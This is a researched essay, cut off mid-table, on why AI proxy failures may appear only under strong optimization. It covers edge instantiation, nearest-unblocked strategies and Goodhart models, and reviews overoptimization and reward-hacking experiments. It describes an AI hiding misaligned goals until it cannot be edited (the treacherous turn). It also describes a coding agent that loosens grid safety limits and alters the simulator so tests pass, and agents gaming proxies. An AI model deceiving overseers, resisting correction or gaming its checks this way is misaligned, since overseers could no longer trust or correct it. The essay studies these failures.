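# Why weak optimizers may not show edge-case failures, and the omnipotence test for AI safety designs

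## What are edge-case failures in AI, and when is an optimizer weak?

In AI safety, an edge-case failure occurs when an AI finds a strategy outside the ordinary range that scores very high on the measure it pursues but causes harm. For example, an AI told to make people smile might paralyze their faces into a grin. Some writers on AI risk argue that these failures may appear only when an AI searches hard enough to find such extreme strategies. If so, good behavior in a weaker AI is poor evidence that a stronger one with the same goal will behave well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the argument's main author, used it to derive the omnipotence test, in which designers consider whether a design would stay safe, or fail safely, if the AI knew everything and could bring about any outcome.

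Most of the vocabulary dates from the mid-2010s. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described "perverse instantiation", in which an AI fulfills its goal by means its programmers never had in mind. Yudkowsky worked out narrower versions of the idea on the website Arbital. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, from LessWrong, the forum whose team later took over Arbital's contents, dates this writing to about 2015 to 2017. The examples are older, and the best known dates from 2001.

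### Optimizers and proxies

A travel website that looks for the cheapest journey from London to Naples uses an *optimizer*, a process that searches among options and picks one that scores high on some measure. The ticket price is its *proxy*, the measure it optimizes. The site's designers want a journey that is cheap and reasonably quick and that leaves the traveler fit to do something on arrival. This is the *intended value*, which price only approximates. The *strategy space* is the set of strategies an optimizer can generate and carry out, here the journeys the program can put together. *Search power* depends on how many options, and what kinds, the optimizer can find and compare.

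Suppose a program looks for the cheapest journey but knows only the direct flights of three airlines. It finds an ordinary flight, the traveler is content, and price seems like a good measure. If the program could also combine every bus, ferry and night train in Europe, the cheapest journey might take fifty hours and include two nights on station benches, even though the objective is the same. The first program was a *weak optimizer*, meaning that its search power was too small to reach the strategies for which its objective goes wrong.

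Whether an optimizer is weak in this sense depends on its proxy as much as on its search power. The level of search power at which an edge-case failure becomes likely is the *threshold*, and it differs from one proxy to the next. Even a system with little search power can fail from the start if its proxy is badly chosen. A system may also outperform people at its task and still be weak, because its proxy is nearly correct.

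### Smiles and edge instantiation

The standard example began as a serious proposal. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, suggested first building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into much more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machines had just done. Hibbard was more careful than most retellings suggest. He warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because the machine might then learn to let unhappy people die.

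Yudkowsky simplified the proposal to an AI that makes as many smiles as it can. In *Edge instantiation*, he argues that such an AI would end up filling the reachable universe with molecular smiley faces. With a fixed stock of matter *M* and faces of mass *m*, the AI can make *M*/*m* faces, so halving the mass of each face doubles the score. The goal doesn't specify a mass, so the best plan is to make each face the smallest object that still counts as a smile under the AI's concept, and that object looks nothing like the smiling people in the training pictures.

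Yudkowsky calls this tendency of a proxy's maximum to lie at an extreme that the designers would not recognize as what they meant *edge instantiation*. It is worse than ambiguity because an AI that chose at random among all the things that count as smiles might well choose a normal one, whereas an AI that looks for the highest count goes to an extreme every time.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the general problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the solution may be highly undesirable: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." The travel program's objective depends only on price, so *k* is one. Duration, changes and sleep are unconstrained and trade off against price, so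 the program will give up a whole night of the traveler's sleep to save a cent.

Russell was right to qualify his claim with "often." In *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, Stuart Armstrong observes that the claim is likely to hold when the system pushes a variable to unusual values, but is less obvious when the variable need only reach some plausible level. Yudkowsky replies with the example of the sorcerer's apprentice, which shows that capping a goal doesn't limit how hard an AI searches for ways to achieve it. An AI must fill a cauldron, and its goal is worth 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Extra water can't raise the score above 1, but the AI can raise the *probability* of scoring 1, say from 99.9% to 99.99%, by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron in case one of them breaks or somebody removes the water. An AI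 that maximizes its expected score would therefore build the helpers, even though they flood the workshop.

Hibbard (2006) rejected the smiley-face scenario, arguing that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, it will also be possible to build a system that recognizes human expressions better than we do and that tiny pictures of faces will not fool. Yudkowsky gave two answers in *Magical Categories* (2008). One is that a set of labeled photographs of smiles, frowns, cats and boats fits both a concept of "smile" that excludes molecular faces and one that includes them, equally well. Which concept the machine learns depends on how it generalizes, and the photographs cannot determine that.

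His other answer is more damaging to Hibbard's proposal, and it already contains the weak-optimizer argument. It grants Hibbard everything he asked for and assumes the AI recognizes real human smiles perfectly. The AI "would appear to work correctly during its childhood", when it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Later, with its own nanotechnology, it could wire human faces into a permanent smile and copy them in bulk. Better recognition fixes the definition of a smile, but the AI could still produce smiles without making anyone happy.

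Hibbard (2003) had given a stronger defense of the proposal on a mailing list five years earlier. He wrote that an intelligent machine predicts long-term effects, so it would learn that happiness goes with family, food, freedom and friends, and that drug addiction goes with misery. He compared it to a baby whose love for its mother starts from warmth and milk and grows into something much richer. The dispute is about whether a machine's goals deepen in this way as its knowledge does. Yudkowsky assumes that they do so only if someone builds the machine that way. This is the orthogonality thesis, that high intelligence can go with nearly any goal. He also assumes that human values are too complex to write down in full. If either assumption were false, there would be much less to fear from a machine that maximizes its goal. Hibbard's account has a gap, because the model he describes predicts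 what makes people look and sound happy, and a sufficiently good model of that would cover drugs and mannequins as well as friends.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

A designer who foresees a bad strategy can forbid it. Bostrom considers doing this with the smiling AI, according to John Danaher's summary of the book for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute. The programmers forbid the AI to interfere directly with facial muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them instead. The close variant that an optimizer turns to when a strategy is forbidden is called the *nearest unblocked strategy*.

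The longest illustration, in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, is an AI whose goal is human happiness, measured by the state of people's brains. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Encouraged, the programmers add computing power, which expands its strategy space to include giving people heroin, and it starts to plan how. The programmers notice in time and add a penalty of 100 units for administering heroin, so the AI moves on to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the official schedule, and it looks into inventing a new one. They manage to define and penalize a category for forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, and it designs a separate machine to do the forcing. It then considers paying humans to do it, and later an advertising campaign to get people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty, it returns to helping landladies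 take out the garbage.

All seems well at that point, but the AI keeps growing more capable until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. It then finds that it can alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates, which no penalty covers. In each round, the AI's best available strategy was bad, a penalty removed it, and the next best looked acceptable. Then the AI's options expanded to include a strategy very like the original, changed just enough to escape the penalty.

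The recurrence depends on three preconditions:

1. The AI chooses by consequences, or runs some similar search. If heroin scored well because it led to a certain brain state, whatever else leads to that brain state will score well too.
2. The domain is rich, meaning that nobody can list all the neighbors of a forbidden strategy. In tic-tac-toe a ban on the center square is watertight, because a person can check the other eight and see that none of them does the same job. Chemistry offers no such list.
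3. The designers have no exact definition of the value at stake. Chess is far too complicated for people to identify every good move, yet a chess program needs no endless patches, because the rules define exactly which final positions count as a win.

Human behavior gives some support for this. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, firms often shift to one that barely complies if they expect no trouble as long as they follow the letter of the law. Hibbard worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes", so he proposed learned emotions instead of rules.

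Designers also leave gaps because many strategies never occur to them. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* gives the example of a request to "get my mother out of the burning building". Blowing up the building would get her out, but someone who hears the request does not think of doing that. People discard such plans before they are aware of having considered them, so the request sounds safer than it is.

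Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also wrote for Arbital, agreed with most of this in a comment there but drew a different lesson. He thought designs of the form "maximize this, except by the following bad means" already looked doomed, so he expected reasonable people to be working on something else. Yudkowsky replied that he would bet that the alternatives, once spelled out, would also take a maximum over a rich space at some point. They therefore disagreed about whether the problem in the happiness story is limited to one family of designs or applies to nearly every advanced AI.

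### Context disaster and its two forms

In the smile and happiness stories, an AI behaves well, becomes more capable, and then does harm, even though it still makes decisions the same way. Arbital's *Context disaster* gives this pattern its name. According to LessWrong, researchers would now call it misgeneralization.

The concept is a reply to what Danaher called the safety test objection, that rigorous testing in a confined setting should show whether an AI is friendly before anyone releases it. Statistical guarantees hold for repeated random draws from one barrel, but testing a weak AI to predict a strong one is like drawing from one barrel to predict the contents of another. The tests may still be informative if the two AIs are alike in the relevant respects, but someone has to argue that they are. General doubt about induction is no reason to deny the likeness, so Yudkowsky offers specific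 mechanisms that could make the two AIs differ, and he puts most weight on two of these mechanisms.

In the first, new options change which strategy is best. A weak AI that maximizes smiles can get them only by doing its work well. A more capable one can also administer heroin, stretch mouths with steel fingers or manufacture tiny faces, and one of these now scores highest. The AI deceives no one at any stage. While it is weak, its best strategy is good for people, and an observer with complete access to its plans would find nothing wrong.

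The other is the *treacherous turn*, Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well on purpose while weak and pursues its own aims once nobody can stop it. Here the AI has noticed that its goal differs from what its programmers want. It can predict that they would edit the goal if they saw it handing out heroin, and an edited AI would produce fewer smiles in the long run. So it hands out none, and acts in whatever way will reassure them. (A leftover class, "revving into the red", covers systems in which heavier computation sends some internal part off course in another way, for instance by letting tiny probabilities of enormous stakes take over its decisions.)

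The weak-optimizer argument concerns the first form. This form requires no hidden aims or understanding of human psychology, so it applies to programs as simple as the travel search, and a perfect lie detector would not help. The argument covers the period when the extreme strategy is still outside the AI's strategy space. The same AI can later move into the second form. Once the smile-maximizer can think of heroin and foresee how its programmers would respond, it may behave exactly as before, but now to avoid that response.

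## Why would such failures appear only when search is strong?

Arbital also states the weak-optimizer argument semi-formally. Let *V* be the intended value, set to 0 for the case in which nobody runs the AI, and let *U* be the proxy. Π₁ is the narrow set of strategies the AI has at first, and Π₂ is the wider set it has later. At each stage the AI chooses the strategy with the highest expected *U*, which gives π₁ from the narrow set and π₂ from the wide one. The failure occurs when

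E[*V* | π₁] > 0 and E[*V* | π₂] < 0,

where E[*V* | π] is the intended value to expect from strategy π. If the wide set includes the narrow one, the AI can't do worse by *U*, because π₁ is still available. No such guarantee holds for *V*, which plays no part in the choice.

In a treacherous turn, the same two inequalities hold under the programmers' forecast, but the AI itself already expects the long-run *V* of π₁ to be negative.

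The inequalities define a pattern but don't show that it is likely. Its likelihood depends on how bad options are distributed through the strategy space and on how a search handles rare ones.

### Small chances and small errors

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant gives two examples in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018). The first uses a million random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A number picked blindly has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4. Garrabrant gives 0.006%, but that is the chance of landing more than 4 away from zero in either direction. Around 32 of the million numbers will exceed 4, so the largest is practically certain to be above 4.

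The second example uses numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One optimizer picks the number furthest from 0.499, and another picks the number furthest from 0.501. With ten numbers to choose from, the first picks a number in the upper half about 51% of the time and the second about 49%, so an observer could hardly tell them apart. With a million numbers, the search is strong enough that this 0.002 difference leads to opposite choices, and the first almost always picks a number just below 1 while the second almost always picks one just above 0.

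The opposite choice is almost as good here, though. Someone who wanted the number furthest from 0.501 and got 1 instead of 0 has a distance of 0.499 instead of 0.501. The example shows that strong search makes the *choice* sensitive to small errors. A disaster also requires an option whose proxy score is very different from the rating that the people who wrote the proxy would give it.

### One exploit in a million

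In a simple model, one option in a million is an exploit, with a proxy score of 10 and a true value of −100. Every other option has a proxy score equal to its true value, which is drawn at random from the standard normal distribution. The proxy is therefore exactly right for 999,999 options in a million.

The optimizer examines *n* options and takes the one with the highest score. Ordinary options almost never reach 10, so it takes an exploit whenever it finds one. If *p* is the share of exploits, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 1% for 10,000 options. The best ordinary option among 10,000 averages 3.85, so the average true value of the optimizer's choice is 0.99 × 3.85 − 0.01 × 100, or about 2.8.

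| Options examined | Chance of an exploit | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2,500 | 0.25% | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.9 | −5.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 8.1 | −61 |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table, but the average true value peaks at around 2,500 options and falls below zero at around 40,000. Someone watching single runs would not notice the peak, because at 10,000 options, 99 runs in 100 still give a better result than a typical run at 100 options. The average has dropped only because the remaining 1 run in 100 is bad enough to pull it down.

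The threshold depends mostly on how rare the exploits are. If a small fraction *p* of the options are exploits, an optimizer that examines 1/*p* options has about a 63% chance of finding one. If one option in a hundred were an exploit, a search of 100 options would already fail more often than not, and there would be no period of good behavior to mislead anyone.

The exploit's score also matters. If it scored 3 instead of 10, a search of 100 options that found it would usually select it, since the best ordinary option averages only 2.5. A search of a million options would pass it over, because the best ordinary option would then average 4.9. In that case, the stronger optimizer is safer. Strong search selects only flaws that score higher than every good option, so the argument depends heavily on edge instantiation, the claim that the flaws are at the top of the scale.

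### Two meanings of "cannot"

People who make the argument often say that a weak AI cannot reach the harmful strategy. This can mean that the AI is unable to find the strategy at all, or only that it is unlikely to. The model covers only the second case, since any search in it could find the exploit but a short one seldom does. Many weak searches can therefore be as risky as one strong search. Ten thousand separate searches of 100 options examine a million options in total, and the chance that at least one finds an exploit is the same 63% as for a single search of a million.

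The other meaning is that the strategy lies outside the AI's strategy space. The travel program that searches only direct flights will never propose two nights on station benches, even if a million travelers use it. For the weak system, *p* is exactly zero, and it becomes positive only when the system gains a new capability. Arbital's definition points to this second meaning, since it limits the set Π to strategies "tractable for the AI to understand and invent". New equipment can also add strategies. An AI that knows all about smiles can't stretch anyone's mouth until it controls a robot hand.

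The two meanings call for different precautions. More runs, or a deliberate search for bad options, can reveal a rare strategy, but not one that depends on chemistry the AI doesn't know. Under the second meaning, though, designers can watch for the particular new ability that brings the danger, whereas in the model the danger grows with every option examined.

Under either meaning, the threshold disappears if mild versions of the failure come first. In Arbital's own account of the smile-maximizer, the AI finds out while it is still fairly weak that its robots can make people smile by tickling them. It might also pull someone's face into a grin with robotic fingers, or draw smiling faces with a marker. None of this does much harm, and all of it shows the programmers what the AI is optimizing for, provided they don't dismiss it as cute.

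The model can also include mild exploits. If one option in a hundred scores 4 but has a true value of −1, a search of 100 options will pick a bad one in most runs, while still being unlikely to find a serious exploit. The argument therefore applies to proxies whose exploits are rare, score above every good option and have no common, milder versions. Nobody can assume this of proxies in general. The happiness-maximizer's programmers did get a warning when they noticed its plans for heroin, but they responded with a patch that removed only the symptom.

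### Heavy tails and light tails

The exploit model has a single error of fixed size, while real proxies have errors of every size. Several researchers have analyzed this second case, usually under the heading of Goodhart's law ("When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..."). They write the score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *X* is the error, and calculate the expected *V* when *U* is very high.

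The effect of strong search depends heavily on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A normal distribution has a light tail, so very large errors are extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Suppose an option's score is the sum of its true value *V* and an error *X*. If *V* and *X* are independent and both standard normal, the most likely way to reach a score of 20 is 10 from each, so half the score is true value. If only the error has a heavy tail, the most likely way is a very large error on an option of ordinary value.

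*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of each case for an optimizer that accepts only options that score above some threshold, assuming that error and value are independent. If the error's tail is heavy, and heavy enough compared with the value's, then as the threshold rises the expected value falls back to the average of all options, which is what choosing at random would give. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, expected value rises without bound.

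They focus mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models. People compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the language model toward answers with high predicted ratings. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, hoping that a model that stays close to it can't exploit the reward model's errors very far. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

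The penalty doesn't prevent this when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*³. A language model could behave exactly as before, except that once in 100,000 answers it gives one whose error exceeds a million. This adds at least 10 to its average reward, while the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. By giving answers with even larger errors even more rarely, the model can get arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily little divergence, though its answers are on average no more useful than before.

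Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The small model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts, but Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also used an automated attack to search for strings with very high scores. The highest-scoring string it found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would have raised average reward by about 0.02 while producing a divergence of about 13.

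This is good news, but Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the reward, which is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error. The attack also covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and a stronger one might find worse. The assumption of independence seems to be false in practice, too. With light tails and independent errors, more optimization should never hurt, yet in earlier experiments at OpenAI the true quality of answers rose and then fell as optimization increased. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true value, so that whatever earns an undeserved score also makes the answer worse.

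In one example, the proxy is right on average at every level of true value and still fails. Only options with true values between −1 and 1 have any error, and that error varies more than true value does. Nearly all the top proxy scores then belong to options in that range with large positive errors, so the true value of the optimizer's choice never gets much above 1, however hard it searches.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. When value and error are jointly normal, the expected value at a high score *m* is about

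*m* (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*),

where *a* is the variance of the value, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. This is a straight line. If the proxy helps a weak optimizer it will go on helping a strong one, and if it harms, it harms from the start. Normal errors therefore can't produce the pattern in the weak-optimizer argument, even when they depend on value.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to occur where the value is low, and optimizing the proxy drives the expected value to zero, its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the strong form of the law, in which over-optimization does harm, and distinguish it from a weak form, in which over-optimization is merely useless. How the error depends on the value also matters, and in Majka and El-Mhamdi's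 example that dependence makes the value fall faster when the error's tail is lighter.

Despite its title, *Catastrophic Goodhart* is mostly about the weak form. The word "catastrophic" echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network completely loses one skill while learning another, according to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier forum post on the same result. The post's assumptions don't imply unboundedly bad outcomes. If errors are unrelated to value, the worst that strong search can do is pick an average option. The exploit model ends in disaster because its one error, of 110 points, always comes with a true value of −100. Showing that strong search would be harmful, and not just wasted, therefore requires a reason why large errors and great harm would occur together.

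### From an imperfect proxy to disaster

One explanation is that the things people care about compete for resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes, all of which people want more of. The proxy includes only some of them, and a resource constraint prevents all of them from rising together. In this model, if the optimizer settles at a state that maximizes the proxy, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, lowering it would free resources for one that the proxy includes, and the proxy could still rise.

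Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality. Suppose the site starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As the optimizer shifts resources toward revenue and quality, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls. If no attribute can go below zero, the optimizer ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and quality, zero for the other two, and a total of about 14.

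Unlike the rare exploit, this failure comes from carrying a useful trade too far, and no single option is dangerous. A weak optimizer stops while the trade is still worth making. Under stronger optimization, utility reaches a turning point instead of dropping suddenly, so someone able to measure it would see its growth slow before it fell.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) also proves a stronger theorem. Suppose that any large enough change, in any direction, leads to a world that is either impossible or undesirable. Then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually makes people arbitrarily badly off, provided that some attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS said the result was roughly that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if there is an arbitrarily bad area to go to.

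The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that the condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because an attribute missing from the proxy may have a harmless minimum. Suppose people care equally about happiness *x* and beauty *y*, neither can go below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An optimizer that pursues only happiness ends at about *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0. If the world started at (3, 3), total value has dropped from 6 to 4.25. If it started at (2, 2), total value has risen from 4 to 4.25, even though all the beauty is gone. The condition is too strong because it can't hold if there is any limit to how bad things can get, and a proxy can still fail in a world with such a limit.

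Neth replaces it with a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today and any possible world with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today's. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy all the way must leave people worse off than doing nothing. This argument is better than the original, but its conclusion is more modest, since people may end up only slightly worse off. It also covers only the long run, and Neth is clear that it does not establish how quickly the harm arrives.

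The best defense of the original argument is that some attributes, such as the amount of breathable air, are disastrous at their minimum. Neth's example ends well because a world without beauty can still be worth living in. The strength of the argument therefore depends on what the proxy leaves out. A proxy that included everything people need to survive would be much less dangerous than one that counted smiles.

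Both versions also assume that the optimizer can lower one attribute without lowering the others. A company that needs healthy workers to earn revenue won't destroy their health, even if it measures only revenue. Such dependencies protect people from weak optimizers, including the early smile-maximizer. A stronger optimizer may find a way to get the revenue without the workers, or the smiles without the pleasure. This seems to me the most convincing reason why the harm would appear only when search is strong. It also implies that the harm won't appear if no strategy can remove the dependency.

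The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), doubts a more general version of the step, in which any slight error in a goal is fatal under extreme optimization. The argument is that the true goal and the slightly wrong one agree over a limited range of options but diverge over a vastly larger one, where the best option by the wrong goal is no better than a random one. Carlsmith says that this is not an "airtight argument", and that its defenders need to say much more about when and why the goals diverge. He also points out that it would apply to people, since their values differ too. If every small difference were fatal, almost everyone would have to regard almost everyone else's ideal future as worthless, and he thinks many people's ideal futures would be far better than that.

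If the proxy is never off by more than some amount *e* on any option in the wide search space, then the option that maximizes it has a true value at most 2*e* below that of the best option available. This limit holds however powerful the search is. A proxy that is only slightly wrong everywhere is therefore safe to optimize, and the danger comes from one that is slightly wrong on familiar options but badly wrong on some unfamiliar one.

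His critics can answer by giving conditions under which the agreement does break down. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a toy problem in which a small error in the proxy is enough. An agent earns a large reward *M* whenever it reaches its final goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy also gives *M*/20 for each step the agent spends at an intermediate goal, which is useful only as a means of reaching the final goal. If the wait after each success is a thousand steps, going for the final goal earns only about *M*/1000 per step, so an agent that maximizes the proxy stays at the intermediate goal and never reaches the final one.

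*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers a more general answer. It considers objectives that reward outcomes regardless of how the AI brings them about. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behavior is safe, and catastrophe requires competence. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted. A very capable one could reduce outages by loosening the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass, leaving the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The paper also proves that, however little information the designers supply about what they want, there is some proxy that does better than the starting point when optimized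 to some limited degree. It calls this result Goldilocks' Law.

Marklund and colleagues' central theorem sets a minimum on the information that a safe objective must contain. The minimum grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and as it becomes harder to know in advance which outcomes the AI will be able to bring about. How alarming this is depends on the numbers assumed. If the safety threshold is 0.5, a capable agent with an arbitrary goal scores at most about 0.001, and no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the minimum is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which designers could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive amounts by supposing that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that a safe objective would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

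The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other, so an AI that learned one blackout was bad would learn nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement stays very large, but they leave fuller kinds of generalization to future work. They also leave open whether the theorem covers systems whose training stops before release, since such systems no longer explicitly optimize an objective.

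## What happens in experiments when optimization is turned up?

Testing the weak-optimizer argument requires a flawed proxy, a separate measure of the intended value, and a way to increase search power. Researchers have increased search power by using larger models, training them for longer, giving them finer control, or letting them choose from more candidate answers. Some of these experiments produced sudden failures and others a gradual decline.

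### Sudden drops in simulated traffic

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained agents on them by reinforcement learning, and then scored the agents by the intended reward. They raised search power mainly by enlarging the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation.

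In the clearest case, the agent controls a car that is about to join a highway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merge, which slows the traffic behind them a little. Agents with larger networks stop the car on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway then don't have to brake, so the average speed rises even though the passengers on the ramp are stuck.

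True reward fell for five of the nine proxies as the networks grew. For four of these, it fell sharply at a particular network size, where the agent switched to a different kind of behavior. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition and conclude that extrapolating from visible trends will not catch every failure. Checking whether proxy and true reward usually rise together would not catch every failure either, since the two were positively correlated in most of their cases.

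These are the best experimental examples of a threshold, but there are only four, and three come from the traffic simulation. The fourth, from the COVID simulation, is debatable. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure because the true reward also included political cost, which the proxy left out, but some governments might prefer the larger networks' policy.

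The other four proxies did no harm as the networks grew. One rewarded the Atari agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks both flew better and scored more points. Another Atari proxy was harmless at every network size, but it reduced the true reward when the agent trained for longer. In the traffic task, true reward also fell when the agent could set its acceleration more precisely. A proxy that is harmless as one kind of search power increases can therefore still do harm when another kind increases.

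### A gradual rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied language models at OpenAI. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate the gold model's choices on 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which followed a smooth curve.

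The experiments used reinforcement learning and best-of-*n*, which has the language model write *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To put both methods on a scale, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. For best-of-*n* this has an exact formula, ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is zero for a single answer, about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and about 10 for the best of 60,000. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so they took its square root, *d*. The gold score *R*, set to zero for the original model, then fits these curves:

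best-of-*n*: *R* = *d* (α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d* (α − β ln *d*)

The constants α and β come from the data. Roughly, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors cancel that improvement. β decreased smoothly as proxy size increased.

The first curve is a parabola that peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The decline is extremely slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*. If the gold score peaked at 1,000 candidates, it would take about 50 billion to bring it back to its starting level. The second curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. In reinforcement learning without a penalty for drifting, *d* grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a score that peaked at step 1,000 would be back at its starting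 level by about step 2,700. The same proxy therefore allows a much wider margin under best-of-*n* sampling than under reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results only up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. This is strong evidence against a sudden, unexpected drop in the gold score in that range. It also means that someone who can measure the gold score under weak optimization can estimate where it will begin to decline.

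Later work has mostly found the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the second formula to training methods that have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-*n* accuracy also rose and then fell on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, though accuracy kept improving as *n* grew under a more pessimistic selection rule.

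*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true reward can change as a method like best-of-*n* searches harder: it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper calls the peak between a rise and a fall the "hacking threshold", though the change there need not be abrupt.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and searched up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They also proved that, if true rewards follow a normal distribution, the average gain cannot exceed

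σ √(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, *K* the KL divergence allowed, *M* the number of comparisons, and *p* the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The second term is there because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and nobody has any information about the rest.

The measured peak gains closely followed the square root of ln *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation, though a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. Under either fit, more data raises the peak gain smoothly but slowly. Under the square-root law, squaring the number of comparisons raises it by only about 40%.

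### Fast takeoffs in reinforcement learning

In 2026, much of the research moved to tasks that a program can check, such as coding. In these tasks, a model may find a way to pass the check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. They often measure the share of a model's answers that pass this way, and it can jump within a few dozen training steps.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes an experiment on a small language model with 1 billion parameters. The company asked the model for a story about an ancient forest and secretly added reward whenever the story contained a particular word. Nobody told the model about the word, so it could earn the extra reward only after using the word by chance.

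| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Training steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| whisper | 84% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.8% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.6% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

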